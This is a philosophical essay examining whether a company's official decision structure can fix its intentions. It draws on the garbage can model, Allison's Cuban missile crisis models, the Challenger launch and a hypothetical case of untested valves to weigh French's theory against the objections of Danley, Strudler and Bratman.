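A teacher who ignores the official curriculum still has reasons for what she teaches, but Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, questioned whether an organization's decisions are generally attempts to achieve anything. They described what they called organized anarchies, where goals are inconsistent or vague, members do not really understand how the organization gets its results, and people drift in and out of decisions. Universities were their main example, but they thought almost any organization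 is like this some of the time.

One usually imagines that a problem comes first, that people then look for solutions, and that they finally choose one. Cohen and colleagues instead describe four streams that flow through an organization more or less independently:

- **Problems** are whatever concerns people inside or outside the organization, including pay, status, careers and family troubles.
- **Solutions** are somebody's product, and they often exist before anyone has a use for them. A person who is keen on computers may go around looking for something to computerize.
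- **Participants** come and go, depending on what else they have to do.
- **Choice opportunities** are occasions when people expect the organization to decide something, such as hiring a professor or signing a contract.

A choice opportunity is the garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, and the decision depends heavily on what else is in the can. Suppose a university committee meets to approve a new laboratory. People quarrel about parking, a dean promotes a favorite piece of teaching software, and two professors complain of being overlooked. None of this has much to do with the laboratory, but the committee cannot finish until it stops arguing about these other matters.

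Cohen and colleagues turned a simplified version of this idea into a computer program. In each run, ten choices and twenty problems arrive over the first ten of twenty periods, and ten participants each have a certain amount of energy to spend per period. Each problem takes a fixed amount of energy to solve. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Each participant goes to the choice that seems closest to completion, among those the participant is allowed to work on.
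2. Each problem likewise attaches itself to the accessible choice that seems closest to completion.
3. The participants' energy accumulates at each choice, after a discount of 40% that stands for the limited supply of good solutions.
4. Once the energy spent on a choice equals the total that its attached problems require, the organization makes that choice.

Participants can make a choice in three ways. In *resolution*, they put in enough energy to solve the problems attached to it. In *oversight*, they make the choice quickly, without solving any problems, while the problems are attached to other choices. In *flight*, problems hold up the choice for some time, until they become attached to a more attractive one and the participants can make the original choice. For example, the laboratory committee might argue for months, until the university announces a strategic review. The members then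 take their quarrels to the review, and the committee approves the laboratory in ten minutes.

Cohen and colleagues ran the program for 81 kinds of organization, each with four different orders of arrival, or 324 runs in all. On average, only 1.0 of the ten choices remained unmade at the end, but 12.3 of the twenty problems remained unsolved. Only 40% of the choices that the organizations made solved any problem. That share depended on the workload and on the rules about which problems could attach to which choices:

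| Workload | Any problem can attach to any choice | More important problems can attach to more choices | Each problem can attach to only one choice | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Under the light workload, 45% of choices solved no problems even though the participants had three times the energy they needed to solve them all, so lack of energy does not explain these results. Where the organization ranked its choices, it made 86% of the important early ones by oversight or flight, compared with 54% of the unimportant early ones.

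The table also shows that formal structure matters even in an organized anarchy. When each problem could attach to only one choice, decisions were more than twice as likely to solve a problem as when problems could move to any choice. So a chart might strongly affect how decisions come about without giving the organization a purpose.

But the program has serious flaws. Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran it in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) and found that its agents move in lockstep, nearly the opposite of the chaos the article describes. They concluded that the simulation and the theory are incompatible. In *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (2008), Fioretti and Lomi explain why the agents move together. Participants and problems all use the same measure to pick a choice, so they tend to pick the same one. When they leave, the program can record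 a decision with no problems or participants present. Olsen replied that the design was meant to convey how people in organizations keep meeting the same problems. Fioretti and Lomi answer that the programmers should not have built this in if it is supposed to be a result of the model.

Fioretti and Lomi wrote a new version in which participants, problems, solutions and opportunities move separately and at random. Five of the eight original findings held up, including that most decisions solve no problem and that important opportunities are the least likely to solve one. The other three did not, including the finding that organizations solve their important problems first.

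The main finding survived because a decision by oversight requires only that a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet, while resolution also requires a problem that the participants can solve. Resolution is therefore bound to be rarer if everything moves at random. The simulation shows what would happen if the streams were independent, but not whether they are.

There is little evidence from people. Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, put human subjects in a situation modeled on the original simulation and found that most, but not all, followed a strategy consistent with it. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, observe that people often invoke the theory but rarely study it. The 40% figure comes from a computer simulation and can't be used as an estimate of the share of real decisions that solve a problem.

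Still, most people who have sat on committees will recognize decisions by oversight and flight, and these fit French's theory poorly. The laboratory committee followed the correct procedure, and a new laboratory fits the university's policy of promoting research. By French's 1979 test, the university therefore built the laboratory for a reason of its own. But the committee approved it because the quarrels had moved elsewhere, and might have approved something quite different that same afternoon. Cohen and colleagues add that such organizations often discover what they want by acting. If so, the policy that supposedly explains a decision may not have existed until after the decision was made.

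### Routines and bargains

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, challenged the idea of a single decider using a case where people would expect to find one. His *Essence of Decision* (1971) is about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President Kennedy and a small group of advisers had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Most analysts explained the American naval blockade as they would a sensible person's choice, by listing the nation's goals and options and showing that the blockade was the best option. Allison proposed two other models alongside this one.

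In the organizational process model, government actions are the outputs of large organizations following standard procedures. Leaders can start or stop these procedures but can seldom invent new ones during a crisis. For example, a committee decided on October 4 that a spy plane should fly over western Cuba. The plane did not find the missiles until October 14, partly because the Air Force and the CIA spent days disputing whose pilots should fly it. Each was defending its usual role, and nobody had decided to delay the president's learning about the missiles.

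Routines also limited the choices that reached Kennedy. Several advisers wanted an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, proposed a much larger attack of as many as 500 sorties. Its planners had classed the missiles as mobile and assumed that a small strike might miss some. Civilian experts later worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

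In the bureaucratic politics model, a government's actions result from bargaining among rival leaders who hold different posts, see different parts of the problem and want different things. Allison thought the result was often something none of them had intended. For example, if one director wants a large factory in the north and another wants none, they may end up with a small factory in the south that both consider a mistake.

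French could probably accept that the company has decided to build the southern factory if the board votes for the compromise, whatever each director would have preferred. The case is harder for him to explain if nobody ever votes on the whole plan. One committee might buy the land to please the first director, another might cut the budget to please the second, and a third might move the site to save on taxes. The company would then have a small factory in the south that nobody decided on, even though somebody decided on each step.

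Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that the models need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, reviewing the 1999 revised edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that it does not explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. These are good reasons not to rely on Allison for the history of the crisis. The models are still useful for describing how an organization could act without a single plan, and Metzger and Dalton use them to argue against French in *Seeing the elephant*.

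### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it failed on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching.

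A presidential commission blamed the decision to launch Challenger on a flawed process and found that senior NASA officials had never heard about the engineers' objections. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected something similar. After years of studying records and interviews, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers and engineers had largely followed the rules.

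Vaughan's account begins in 1981, when engineers found after the second shuttle flight that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the designers had not expected. They investigated, concluded that a ring could survive more erosion than this, noted that a second ring stood behind the first, and recommended that the shuttle keep flying. When erosion appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Later the damage grew worse, and on some flights gas got past the first ring. Each time, the engineers analyzed what had happened, judged the risk acceptable and reported their conclusion through NASA's formal reviews before the next launch.

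Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A group comes to accept a departure from its own earlier standard, then uses the new standard to judge the next departure. The engineers were not hiding anything from themselves or, mostly, from their superiors. Some of what looked to outsiders like violations was official procedure. NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and then, as its rules allowed, issued a waiver that let flights continue.

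On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, which had shown serious damage. NASA managers challenged them. Gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers could not give a temperature at which the seal would fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves and reversed the recommendation. The NASA managers on the call considered the matter settled at their level and did not take it higher.

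This last evening is the hardest part to reconcile with Vaughan's conclusion. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe. Official records are also limited in what they can establish, because people who write reports for a formal review have every reason to make their work look like proper procedure. But Vaughan's explanation of the earlier years does not depend on that evening, and by then NASA had been flying with damaged O-rings for more than four years.

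If Vaughan is largely right, Challenger is a more troubling case for French than a company that ignores its chart. The people with the authority to approve the flights did so through the prescribed reviews, so by French's rules, NASA decided to launch. But NASA was also accepting damage that its designers had not expected at all in 1981, and no meeting had decided to accept that much, since each review had approved only a little more than the one before.

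Davidson's definition of agency makes NASA the agent of the disaster if NASA intentionally launched the shuttle, even if it did not intentionally launch it with seals that would fail. But that would not show that NASA intended to take so large a risk, which is what many people who blame NASA have in mind.

### Four kinds of gap

These studies and the earlier research on informal organization describe four ways an organization's official structure can mislead an observer about what the organization intends.

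With **a hidden decider**, the person who makes the decision is not the one named on the chart, as when a retired founder telephones instructions to the board. The founder clearly has an intention, but it may or may not also be the company's, since the founder could be running the company or merely using it. To tell which, one would need to know whether other people treat the founder's instructions as settling what the company does, and whether they would still do so if the founder wanted something for purely private ends.

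When **an unwritten rule replaces a written one**, as in the bank wiring room, there may be no particular person in charge. Whether the unwritten rule expresses the company's purpose, rather than that of a few employees, depends on which rules make up the company's decision structure and how widely people must accept them. An unwritten rule that the board also followed would be more likely to express the company's purpose than the ceiling on output, which the men enforced against management's wishes.

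A company's declared policies may not show what it intends. A company that adopts a pay plan and never uses it may intend to reassure investors without intending to pay anyone according to the plan. Or it may have no settled intention about the plan, if the directors who adopted it were sincere and the managers who ignored it were busy. Reading the policy won't show which is true. It helps to see what happens when an employee cites the policy in an argument, or when following it would cost money.

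In the case of **an outcome no one chose**, there may be no intention to find. Identifying the real decider instead of the official one, or the unwritten rule instead of the written one, does not help, because the outcome was not the aim of any of them. The laboratory committee made a decision that had little to do with any purpose. At NASA, people had a purpose at every step, but nobody chose the accumulated risk. An organization might still deserve blame for carelessness, for instance because it had no procedure for noticing how far its standards had moved, but not for intending the outcome.

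## The argument that a chart cannot fix a company's intentions

The philosopher John Danley answered Peter French in 1980, a year after *The Corporation as a Moral Person* appeared. French had complained of an "anthropocentric bias" against counting companies as moral persons, and Danley seems to have accepted the charge in his title, *Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry*. He defended the traditional view that only human beings can be morally responsible, but his objections to the CID structure do not depend on that view.

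According to the lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency*, Danley first objected that the CID structure does not reflect how people in companies actually make decisions. French might respond by describing the real process instead, but Danley replied that such a structure would no longer be a normative criterion, meaning a standard for telling which acts are the company's. He added that if the official structure, including the company's charter, did define its acts, a company could never act illegally.

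Together these points make an argument against structure-based accounts:

1. In many companies, the official structure differs from the way people make decisions.
2. Where the two differ, the official structure gives wrong answers about what the company decided and intended.
3. A structure that simply matches the way people make decisions cannot separate the company's decisions from everything else its members do.
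4. So neither structure can fix what such a company intends.

Sociologists have good evidence for the first premise, but they have not given a figure for how often it holds. The other two premises are easier to judge with a particular case in mind.

### The untested valves

Imagine a company that makes industrial solvents. Its chart gives a committee of three managers the job of approving suppliers, and its written safety policy allows only valves that an independent laboratory has pressure-tested. The plant engineer, who is not on the committee, finds the suppliers, negotiates with them and fills in the approval forms. For nine years the committee has signed every form he sent, usually without reading it. All the valves he chose in those years had passed the test.

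This spring he arranges to buy from a new supplier whose valves nobody has tested. They are cheaper and will arrive in time for the plant to restart on schedule. He enters the supplier's name and the price on the form and leaves the section on testing blank. The committee signs the form, the accounts department pays, and fitters install the valves.

The engineer intended to use untested valves. The committee members intended to approve a supplier and did not know that the valves were untested. Did the *company* intend to use untested valves?

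French's theory answers such questions by redescribing the acts of members as intentional acts of the company. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (1990), reports that French's 1984 book calls the decision structure a "redescription license" because it lets an observer do this. So the question is whether the solvent company's structure allows anyone to redescribe the purchase as the company's intentional use of untested valves.

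### Decisions made off the chart

In *Seeing the elephant*, Metzger and Dalton ask whether a decision is still corporate on French's account if the power to make it was not where the chart puts it. They say a person may have more power than her post suggests because she has expertise that others lack, or because she controls money or information that they need. The engineer has expertise, since he is the only one who knows much about valves, and he controls information, since the committee learns about suppliers from forms that he fills in.

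French could accept that the engineer's decisions are corporate ones, but then the chart cannot be what makes them corporate. If he denies that they are, it seems to follow that the company has not decided on a valve supplier for nine years, even though it has bought and used many valves in that time.

French has a good answer as long as the committee keeps signing. His rules of procedure do not require the people who ratify a decision to think hard about it. If executive X's bribed vote can help make Gulf Oil's decision, an inattentive signature can presumably help make the solvent company's decision. On this account, the engineer only proposes suppliers, and the company approves them through its committee.

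But this answer does not let French show that the company intended to use untested valves. The committee signed a form with a name and a price on it. In Davidson's terms, their act was intentional under the description "approving the new supplier", but not under "using untested valves". French does allow a company to have an intention that none of its executives shares, so the committee's ignorance does not rule out a company intention to use the valves. But that intention would have to come from the company's policies, and its safety policy forbids the purchase.

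The answer also depends on a formality that may lapse. Suppose that in the tenth year the committee stops meeting, and the accounts department starts paying on the engineer's signature alone to avoid delaying the plant. He buys valves exactly as before, but under the written rules the company no longer decides which valves to buy. It is hard to believe that three signatures given without thought made that difference. The signatures did give the committee a chance to refuse, which matters somewhat, but people who do not read the forms are unlikely to use it.

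### The chart as an idealization

A defender of French might say that every theory simplifies, and that a chart idealizes a company as a frictionless slope idealizes a hill. The philosopher John Ladd, who opposed the idea of corporate moral responsibility, openly idealized organizations in this way. According to Metzger and Dalton, Ladd set out to analyze the "ideology" that organizational decision-making presupposes rather than how companies behave. He granted that an organization's actual goals might differ from its stated ones and that its members might fight over them, but he did not let this affect his analysis.

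Metzger and Dalton object that some organizations and individual decisions lack the features that the idealization assumes. Similarly, a frictionless slope is a reasonable model for a steel ball rolling down a ramp but a poor one for a sofa on a carpet. Where the features are missing, conclusions drawn from them may need reworking.

They also expect small firms, large firms in competitive markets and highly centralized firms to behave most like the idealized single rational decision-maker. Large, older companies tend to rely on standard procedures instead, especially for recurring decisions. Approving suppliers is a recurring decision, so habit is likely to have replaced deliberation, as it has in the solvent company.

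The idealization may therefore be good enough for many purposes. An investor who wants to know roughly how the solvent company will respond to higher steel prices can probably ignore the committee's habits. But the question about the valves concerns a single purchase, for which the idealization is false.

### What the policy rules catch

French's test takes account of a company's policy, which the chart does not show. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) quotes the 1996 version of the test, which is met when an employee's act "is an implementation of its corporate policy, and accords with its procedural rules". The purchase of the valves followed the procedure but broke the safety policy, so by this test it was not an intentional act of the company, even though the committee signed.

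This result has some merit. If the engineer were a rogue whom everyone else would have stopped, the company should be able to disown what he did, and the policy rule explains why it can. The rule also answers a hasty version of Danley's objection, according to which a mistake in the chart is enough to refute French.

Yet for nine years the engineer chose the valves and the committee signed, and the rule counts every one of those purchases as the company's intentional act because the valves happened to have passed the test. This spring the same people did the same things, but the rule does not count the purchase. French could accept this difference, since he requires an act to fit the policy, however that comes about. But if the committee never checked, the policy may have had no influence on any of the purchases, and the engineer may simply have preferred a supplier who tested its valves.

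It is also unclear which policy the purchase has to fit. The company presumably has policies of keeping costs down and restarting the plant on time, and the new valves serve both. If French reasoned as he did about Gulf Oil's profits, he would conclude that the company did have a reason to buy the valves. The test of fit with established policy does not settle how to treat an act that carries out one policy and breaks another.

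French could answer that some policies matter more to a company than others, and that safety comes first in this one. But an observer can hardly learn that from the manual, because almost any manual puts safety first. She would have to study the company's practice instead, and find out what managers do when safety costs money. The safety policy probably does take priority if they have often delayed a restart to test a part, and probably does not if they have always found a reason to go ahead.

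### Whether a company could ever act illegally

Danley's point about illegal acts concerns a company's charter, the legal document that creates the company and states its purposes and powers. Lawyers call an act *ultra vires* if it goes beyond those powers. As Lumen Learning's *Powers of a Corporation* explains, every crime is in some sense ultra vires, because no company has legal authority to commit one. If only acts within the charter are the company's own, then no company has ever committed a crime, and anyone who says otherwise is really talking about the company's employees.

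French does not have to accept this, because a rule can identify an act as someone's without permitting it. A parliament has rules about what counts as passing a law, and a court may still strike down a law that the parliament passed by following them. French's recognition rules can likewise identify a decision as Gulf Oil's whether or not it is legal. Even if the uranium cartel was illegal, joining it could still carry out Gulf's policy of increasing profits.

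Modern company law draws a similar distinction. Under the D.C. Code's *Ultra vires* section (2026), with some listed exceptions, nobody may challenge the validity of a company's action on the ground that the company lacked the power to take it. The provision concerns validity rather than blame, but it would make little sense if an act beyond the company's powers could not be the company's act.

The objection therefore fails when it is about charters, but a stronger version can be made about policies. Many companies have a written policy of obeying the law. Suppose the solvent company has one, and safety regulations ban the untested valves it bought. The purchase violated the company's policy, so by French's test the company did not make it intentionally. Any company could then add a sentence to its manual and ensure that no illegal act by its staff counted as its own intentional act.

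French would surely reject that conclusion. He requires the policy to be *established*, and a sentence that everyone ignores is not an established policy. But to find out whether a policy is established, one has to look at what people in the company do, so the written structure no longer decides the matter.

The reply also does not help with companies that usually follow their written policies. Suppose the solvent company obeys the law nearly all the time, and buying the valves was a rare lapse. The policy is then established, and by French's test the company did not intend the purchase. That may be correct. If it is, a worker injured by a burst valve might still have a claim against the company for carelessness, but he could not truthfully say that it had meant to take the risk.

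### A structure that describes too much

The official structure leads to doubtful conclusions about the valves, so one response is to redraw the chart, putting the engineer in charge of valve purchases and showing the committee as an office that signs things. On this chart, the company did decide to use untested valves, because the person who decides such matters for it chose them knowing that nobody had tested them. Many people would find this more satisfactory than saying that the company intended no such thing.

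Danley's second objection applies to the redrawn chart, which gives the engineer his place because his choices settle which valves the company gets. Suppose he also orders bronze valves for his own boat, filling in the usual form and getting the usual signatures. An accurate description of how the company buys valves would cover this order too, yet no one would say that the company intended to fit out his boat. Excluding the order requires a rule about what the engineer may do in the company's name, and a record of what he does contains no such rule.

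French's treatment of private motives has the same problem. He could set aside executive X's bribe because Gulf's policies gave the company a separate reason for joining the cartel. But suppose the new supplier paid the engineer to choose its valves. If the structure is only a description of how decisions come about, it includes the payment, because the payment is why the company ended up with these valves and not others. Nothing in the description identifies the payment as the engineer's reason and the low price as the company's.

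If a company's decision structure were purely descriptive, French would also lose his contrast between companies and mobs. Pfeiffer makes this point with one of French's own examples, the neighbors who reportedly watched and did nothing while Kitty Genovese was murdered. French classed them as an aggregate, with no decision structure, but Pfeiffer suggests that they may have had a rudimentary one. Perhaps a woman on the second floor saw that a man on the third was calm and decided to do nothing, or perhaps everyone would have run to help if the strongest man in the building had shouted. People who live near each other nearly always influence one another in some such way, so if any pattern of influence counts as a decision structure, almost every group has one.

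This does not quite establish the third premise, because a description of how people make decisions need not list every influence on them. A linguist who describes how people in Glasgow speak will include the rules they follow, and will treat some of what they say as slips of the tongue because it breaks those rules. One could likewise describe the rules that people at the solvent company hold each other to. They may let the engineer choose suppliers and still report him if they learn about the boat. Danley's objection is sound against a structure that only records what happens, but it does not rule out one that describes rules.

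### A chart that binds nobody

Strudler grants that groups can have intentions, but he objects that French never explains what connects a chart to the people named on it. He imagines drawing up a CID structure for an organization made up of himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, who do not know each other. The policies give Strudler discretion to commit a crime, and he paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The act conforms to the chart and the policies, but the structure is a sham, and it would be absurd to say that the three of them acted as a group. Strudler concludes that a CID structure matters only if it has normative authority over the people it names, and that writing a document is not enough to give it that authority.

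French could point out that real companies employ the people on their charts, and his 1996 test does mention employees. Strudler answers with the example of Gustav, who trims trees on Volkswagen's payroll. Volkswagen fires him, he starts his own firm, and Volkswagen hires it to trim the same trees. If employment makes the difference, trimming the trees was an act of Volkswagen before Gustav was fired and is not one now, although he does the same work under the same direction. Strudler considers this arbitrary.

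The engineer at the solvent company is a similar example. If he were an outside consultant and everything else were the same, it would be odd if the answer about what the company intended were different. French could deal with this fairly easily by widening the test to include contractors. But Strudler thinks the arbitrariness reflects a deeper problem, which is that French has not said why being on the payroll and on the chart should make anyone part of a responsible agent. He remarks that a baby belongs to a family but is not part of the agent if the rest of the family commits a crime.

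The graffiti example shows that a chart is not enough, but most companies are unlike the group in it. The people at the solvent company have agreed to work there, and they report to the managers the chart assigns them. Their chart binds them in most matters but may not bind them in all, so a company's structure can be genuine for some decisions and a sham for others. The rule that the committee must sign still has some force, because the accounts department will not pay without a signature. The rule that a laboratory must test the valves may have none if nobody has checked for years whether it is followed.

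"Normative authority" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people treat a rule as binding or that they ought to. The safety policy might have no authority in the first sense but plenty in the second, since the managers published it, the workers rely on it, and a manager who dismissed the engineer for breaking it would have a fair case. Strudler's sham organization lacks both kinds of authority, so the example does not show which kind French needs. If he needs rules that people ought to follow, the testing rule is still part of the structure, but if he needs rules that people treat as binding, it probably stopped being part of it some years ago.

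### How much disorder a structure can survive

Pfeiffer raises a different difficulty, which is how to apply French's criterion to real groups. French classed a group as a conglomerate, such as a company, if it stays the same when its members change, and as an aggregate, such as a mob, if it does not. Pfeiffer doubts that the facts alone can settle whether a group has stayed the same. He imagines people who retired from Gulf ten years ago and now say, "It just isn't the same company." If a court has convicted Gulf of something disgraceful that began after they left, they may insist that so many new people have made it a different company. If they are proud of its recent record, they may say that it is the same company with new staff. Pfeiffer concludes that anyone who applies the criterion must also make a pragmatic judgment about which purposes matter.

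This objection is not very damaging as it stands. People often have a motive for answering a question one way or the other, but the question may still have a correct answer. Pfeiffer is also criticizing French's way of sorting groups, not the chart, and he allows that companies may be moral persons.

Another of his examples, which bears directly on the valves, is a company in a state of anarchy. Its procedures are in disarray, its staff are confused and demoralized, and its structure and policies are "wantonly violated" by an unknown number of them. It is still a company and, by French's criterion, still a conglomerate. But it may no longer have a decision structure, which French had claimed every conglomerate has, and without one there is no basis for saying that the company intends anything.

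The solvent company is much more orderly than this, but the way it buys valves shows the same disorder. Pfeiffer thinks that groups have the features French relies on, such as decision procedures, enforced standards and defined roles, to different degrees. If so, somebody has to say how closely people must follow a structure before it supports claims about what the company intends. Pfeiffer suggests that we might draw this line according to our purposes in blaming or punishing.

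An inspector who wants to make the plant safe might then say that the company intended to use the valves, while a manager deciding whether to dismiss the engineer might say that only the engineer did. Both could be right for their own purposes. French would find this hard to accept, because he thought a company's intentions were facts that did not depend on who was asking. A less relative answer would require a reason, independent of what anyone wants to do about the valves, for drawing the line in one place.

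### Describing practice and setting a standard

French did not rely only on written rules. Pfeiffer summarizes French's 1984 account of an internal decision structure as a complex of "rules, procedures, roles and customs" by which people arrive at the group's policies. Pfeiffer drafted his article at a 1987 seminar that French directed, and French commented on the draft, so he probably did not find the summary badly mistaken. If customs can belong to the structure, the solvent company's habit of leaving valves to the engineer might too.

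The mention of customs allows informal organization to help determine what a company intends. The committee has a custom of signing forms unread, but the company also has a written rule that the committee must approve suppliers, and a policy on testing. The company intended to use the valves if the custom overrides the policy, but not if the policy overrides the custom. French would need a rule about which customs count and which prevails when a custom conflicts with a written policy, and Pfeiffer's summary contains no such rule.

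Danley's solution was to stop attributing intentions to companies in any sense that supports blame. He accused French of using "intend" in a new sense while claiming to use the ordinary one, and thought that a plant or a chess computer could also have intentions in the new sense. This objection has some force in the case of the valves. If "the company did not intend it" means only that the purchase broke one of the company's rules, the injured worker learns nothing from it about whether the company is to blame.

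Danley preferred to compare a company to a machine that a few people control for their own benefit. On this view, *Corporate Moral Agency* reports, one should look for the machine's operators and designers. This works well for the engineer, who knew what he was doing, but less well for the practice of signing forms unread, which let him do it. Nobody designed that practice. It developed over nine years among busy people who trusted a competent colleague, and each of the three managers could say that the other two had signed as well.

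Danley's argument still leaves French with a dilemma about two kinds of structure. The official structure sets a standard, so it can exclude the boat, but it also lets a company disown whatever its manual forbids, even if nobody has opened the manual in years. A record of how things really happen includes the engineer's actual role, but because it sets no standard, it cannot distinguish the valves he bought for the plant from the ones he bought for himself. To escape the dilemma, French would need a structure that people at the company really follow and that the engineer could still violate.

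## The reply that the structure people follow is the one that counts

The most direct way out of Danley's dilemma is to let a company's enacted structure determine its intentions. For the solvent company with the untested valves, this means setting aside the chart and the manual wherever nobody follows them, and asking which rules the staff hold each other to. If they leave the choice of valves to the engineer and would object to anyone who interfered, he chooses valves for the company, whatever its chart shows.

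Some philosophers who believe in group agents already allow for this. Kendy Hess holds that a company has commitments about what is true and what matters, and that these are embedded in how its members do their jobs. Some begin with a board resolution, while others grow out of habit and may never have been put into words. On Hess's account, the structure that matters is the one people follow, so if a company's manual puts safety first but its staff always put the schedule first, the company is committed to the schedule.

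In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit likewise count informal procedures as part of a group's structure. An example in List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) shows that the choice of procedure can determine a group's verdict. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did what the plaintiff alleges, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that two of these conditions are met, but each rejects a different one. All three therefore think that he is not liable, although a majority accepts each condition. He wins unanimously if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each condition and derive the verdict from the results.

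An unwritten custom can give a group a position distinct from those of its members, which is what Peter French wanted the CID structure to do. Suppose the judges have never written their procedure down, but have always voted question by question and would rebuke a colleague who asked for a direct vote on liability. The court then finds the defendant liable, though no judge believes that he is.

### Bratman's kernel and penumbra

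Michael Bratman develops this approach in most detail in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022). He begins with small groups. Two people who paint a house together each intend that they both paint it, and they fit their plans together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Institutions* points out that this account does not extend easily to a large company, because an employee can hardly intend the actions of thousands of people she has never heard of.

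Bratman borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in some way, take that behavior as a standard, and criticize themselves and others for departing from it. Without this attitude, a regularity such as most people in an office drinking coffee at eleven is not a rule. Roth (2023), in a review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains that Bratman understands the attitude as an intention or policy, shared by the people concerned, of conforming to the regularity.

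The people who share the policy are the *kernel* of the rule. People in its *penumbra* follow the rule for other reasons, such as keeping their jobs. In a supermarket, the managers may share a policy of putting the oldest milk at the front of the shelf. The student who stacks the shelves on Saturdays may not care where the milk goes, but puts the oldest at the front because a manager checks.

Some rules concern how to settle questions, such as who decides which products to stock. Bratman calls these procedural rules and thinks of an organization as a web of them. Suppose a medical supply company follows its procedures, and the result is that it will send supplies to a certain country. Its staff then look for a ship and turn down orders that would use up the stock. The result guides what they do next, much as an intention guides a person, and Bratman concludes that it *is* an intention of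 the company. Roth doubts that guiding action in this way is enough to make it an intention, since a person's intention belongs to a large web of other attitudes that a company seems to lack. Bratman answers that the company's members supply that web.

On this view, a company can intend something without having its own reason for it. Some people at the medical supply company may support the shipment out of compassion and others because of promises to donors, and the company need not choose between these reasons. This avoids a difficulty for French, who wanted to say that Gulf's desire for profit caused it to join the cartel, even if the executives voted to join because they were bribed. Bratman needs only the weaker claim that their vote guided what Gulf did afterwards.

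The weaker claim has a drawback, because praise and blame often depend on reasons. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, imagines two companies that adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers. Only the first deserves praise for helping the environment. Bratman could reply that a company's procedures sometimes specify an aim along with an action. But Brown describes an oil company that resolves to reduce its activity in a river delta to protect birds, and makes sure the birds benefit, because green investors are watching. The company still cares only about profit. So Bratman's theory is better at identifying what a company intends than why it intends it.

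### Breaking a rule that nobody wrote

Danley objected that a structure which matches the way people make decisions cannot exclude anything they do. But on Hart's account of rules, people can violate even an unwritten practice if they treat it as binding. If the engineer's colleagues would report him for ordering valves for his boat, they are holding him to a rule, and he has broken it. The enacted structure can therefore exclude some of what people do, which resolves this part of the dilemma.

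However, the members of an organization cannot all go on violating a rule of the enacted structure with everyone's approval. If the fitters, the managers and the directors stop caring whether anyone has tested the valves, the testing rule is no longer part of that structure. This makes the years before the Challenger launch hard to describe. Each review accepted slightly more damage to the O-rings than the last. One could say that the engineers repeatedly departed from their 1981 standard, or that they changed the standard each time. If they saw nothing to criticize in any of the reviews, the enacted structure changed along with their judgments. Anyone who still says that NASA broke its own rules must appeal to the written rules, or to what its engineers ought to have accepted.

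A practice may also fail to settle a new case. For nine years the engineer at the solvent company chose valves that had passed the test. That record fits both a rule that he may choose any valves he likes and a rule that he may choose only tested ones. The untested valves he bought this spring are allowed under the first rule but not the second. Knowing what the committee would have said about untested valves would help, but its members may have had no view until somebody asked. If so, it may be indeterminate whether he broke the rule.

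Bratman's distinction between kernel and penumbra also raises the question of who has to treat the rule as binding. Roth notes that criticism has a different basis in the two groups. A manager in the kernel who departs from the rule acts inconsistently with her own policy, while a worker in the penumbra who does so may only be taking a foolish risk. In a large company, "people treat the rule as binding" could mean that six managers do and everyone else just tries to avoid being caught breaking it.

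### Which customs belong to the company

The limit on output in the bank wiring room was binding, but restricting output was not plausibly Western Electric's own purpose. Anyone who holds that the structure people follow is the one that counts therefore needs a further test to distinguish an organization's own customs from those that merely exist inside it.

One test is whether the custom belongs to the job and continues when the person holding it leaves. If the engineer retires and his successor chooses the valves in the same way, the custom goes with the job. If the committee starts reading the forms again, its members had only trusted him personally. The test is good at ruling out personal influence. Esade's *The blame game*, a summary of work by Rita Mota and Alan Morrison, describes an extreme case, in which a chief executive becomes so dominant that outsiders praise and blame the executive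 instead of the organization. Mota and Morrison think that the organization can then cease to be a moral agent. But durability doesn't show that a custom is the organization's own, since every officer at some border crossings may have taken bribes for generations.

Another test is whether people with formal power know about the custom and tolerate it. This excludes practices that staff hide from their superiors, but it includes too many others, because managers, like the supervisor in the wiring room, tolerate many things they would rather not have. The test also relies on the chart again, since one needs the chart to know whose tolerance counts.

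*A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) does not even require knowledge. In its example, a production manager goes outside formal channels to tell a supervisor to skip a machine's maintenance so that the factory can meet its targets. Schäckermann still treats such decisions as the company's moral responsibility, because the directors are responsible for the controls that ought to catch them. That is a good reason to blame the directors for weak controls, but not to conclude that the company intended to neglect the machine.

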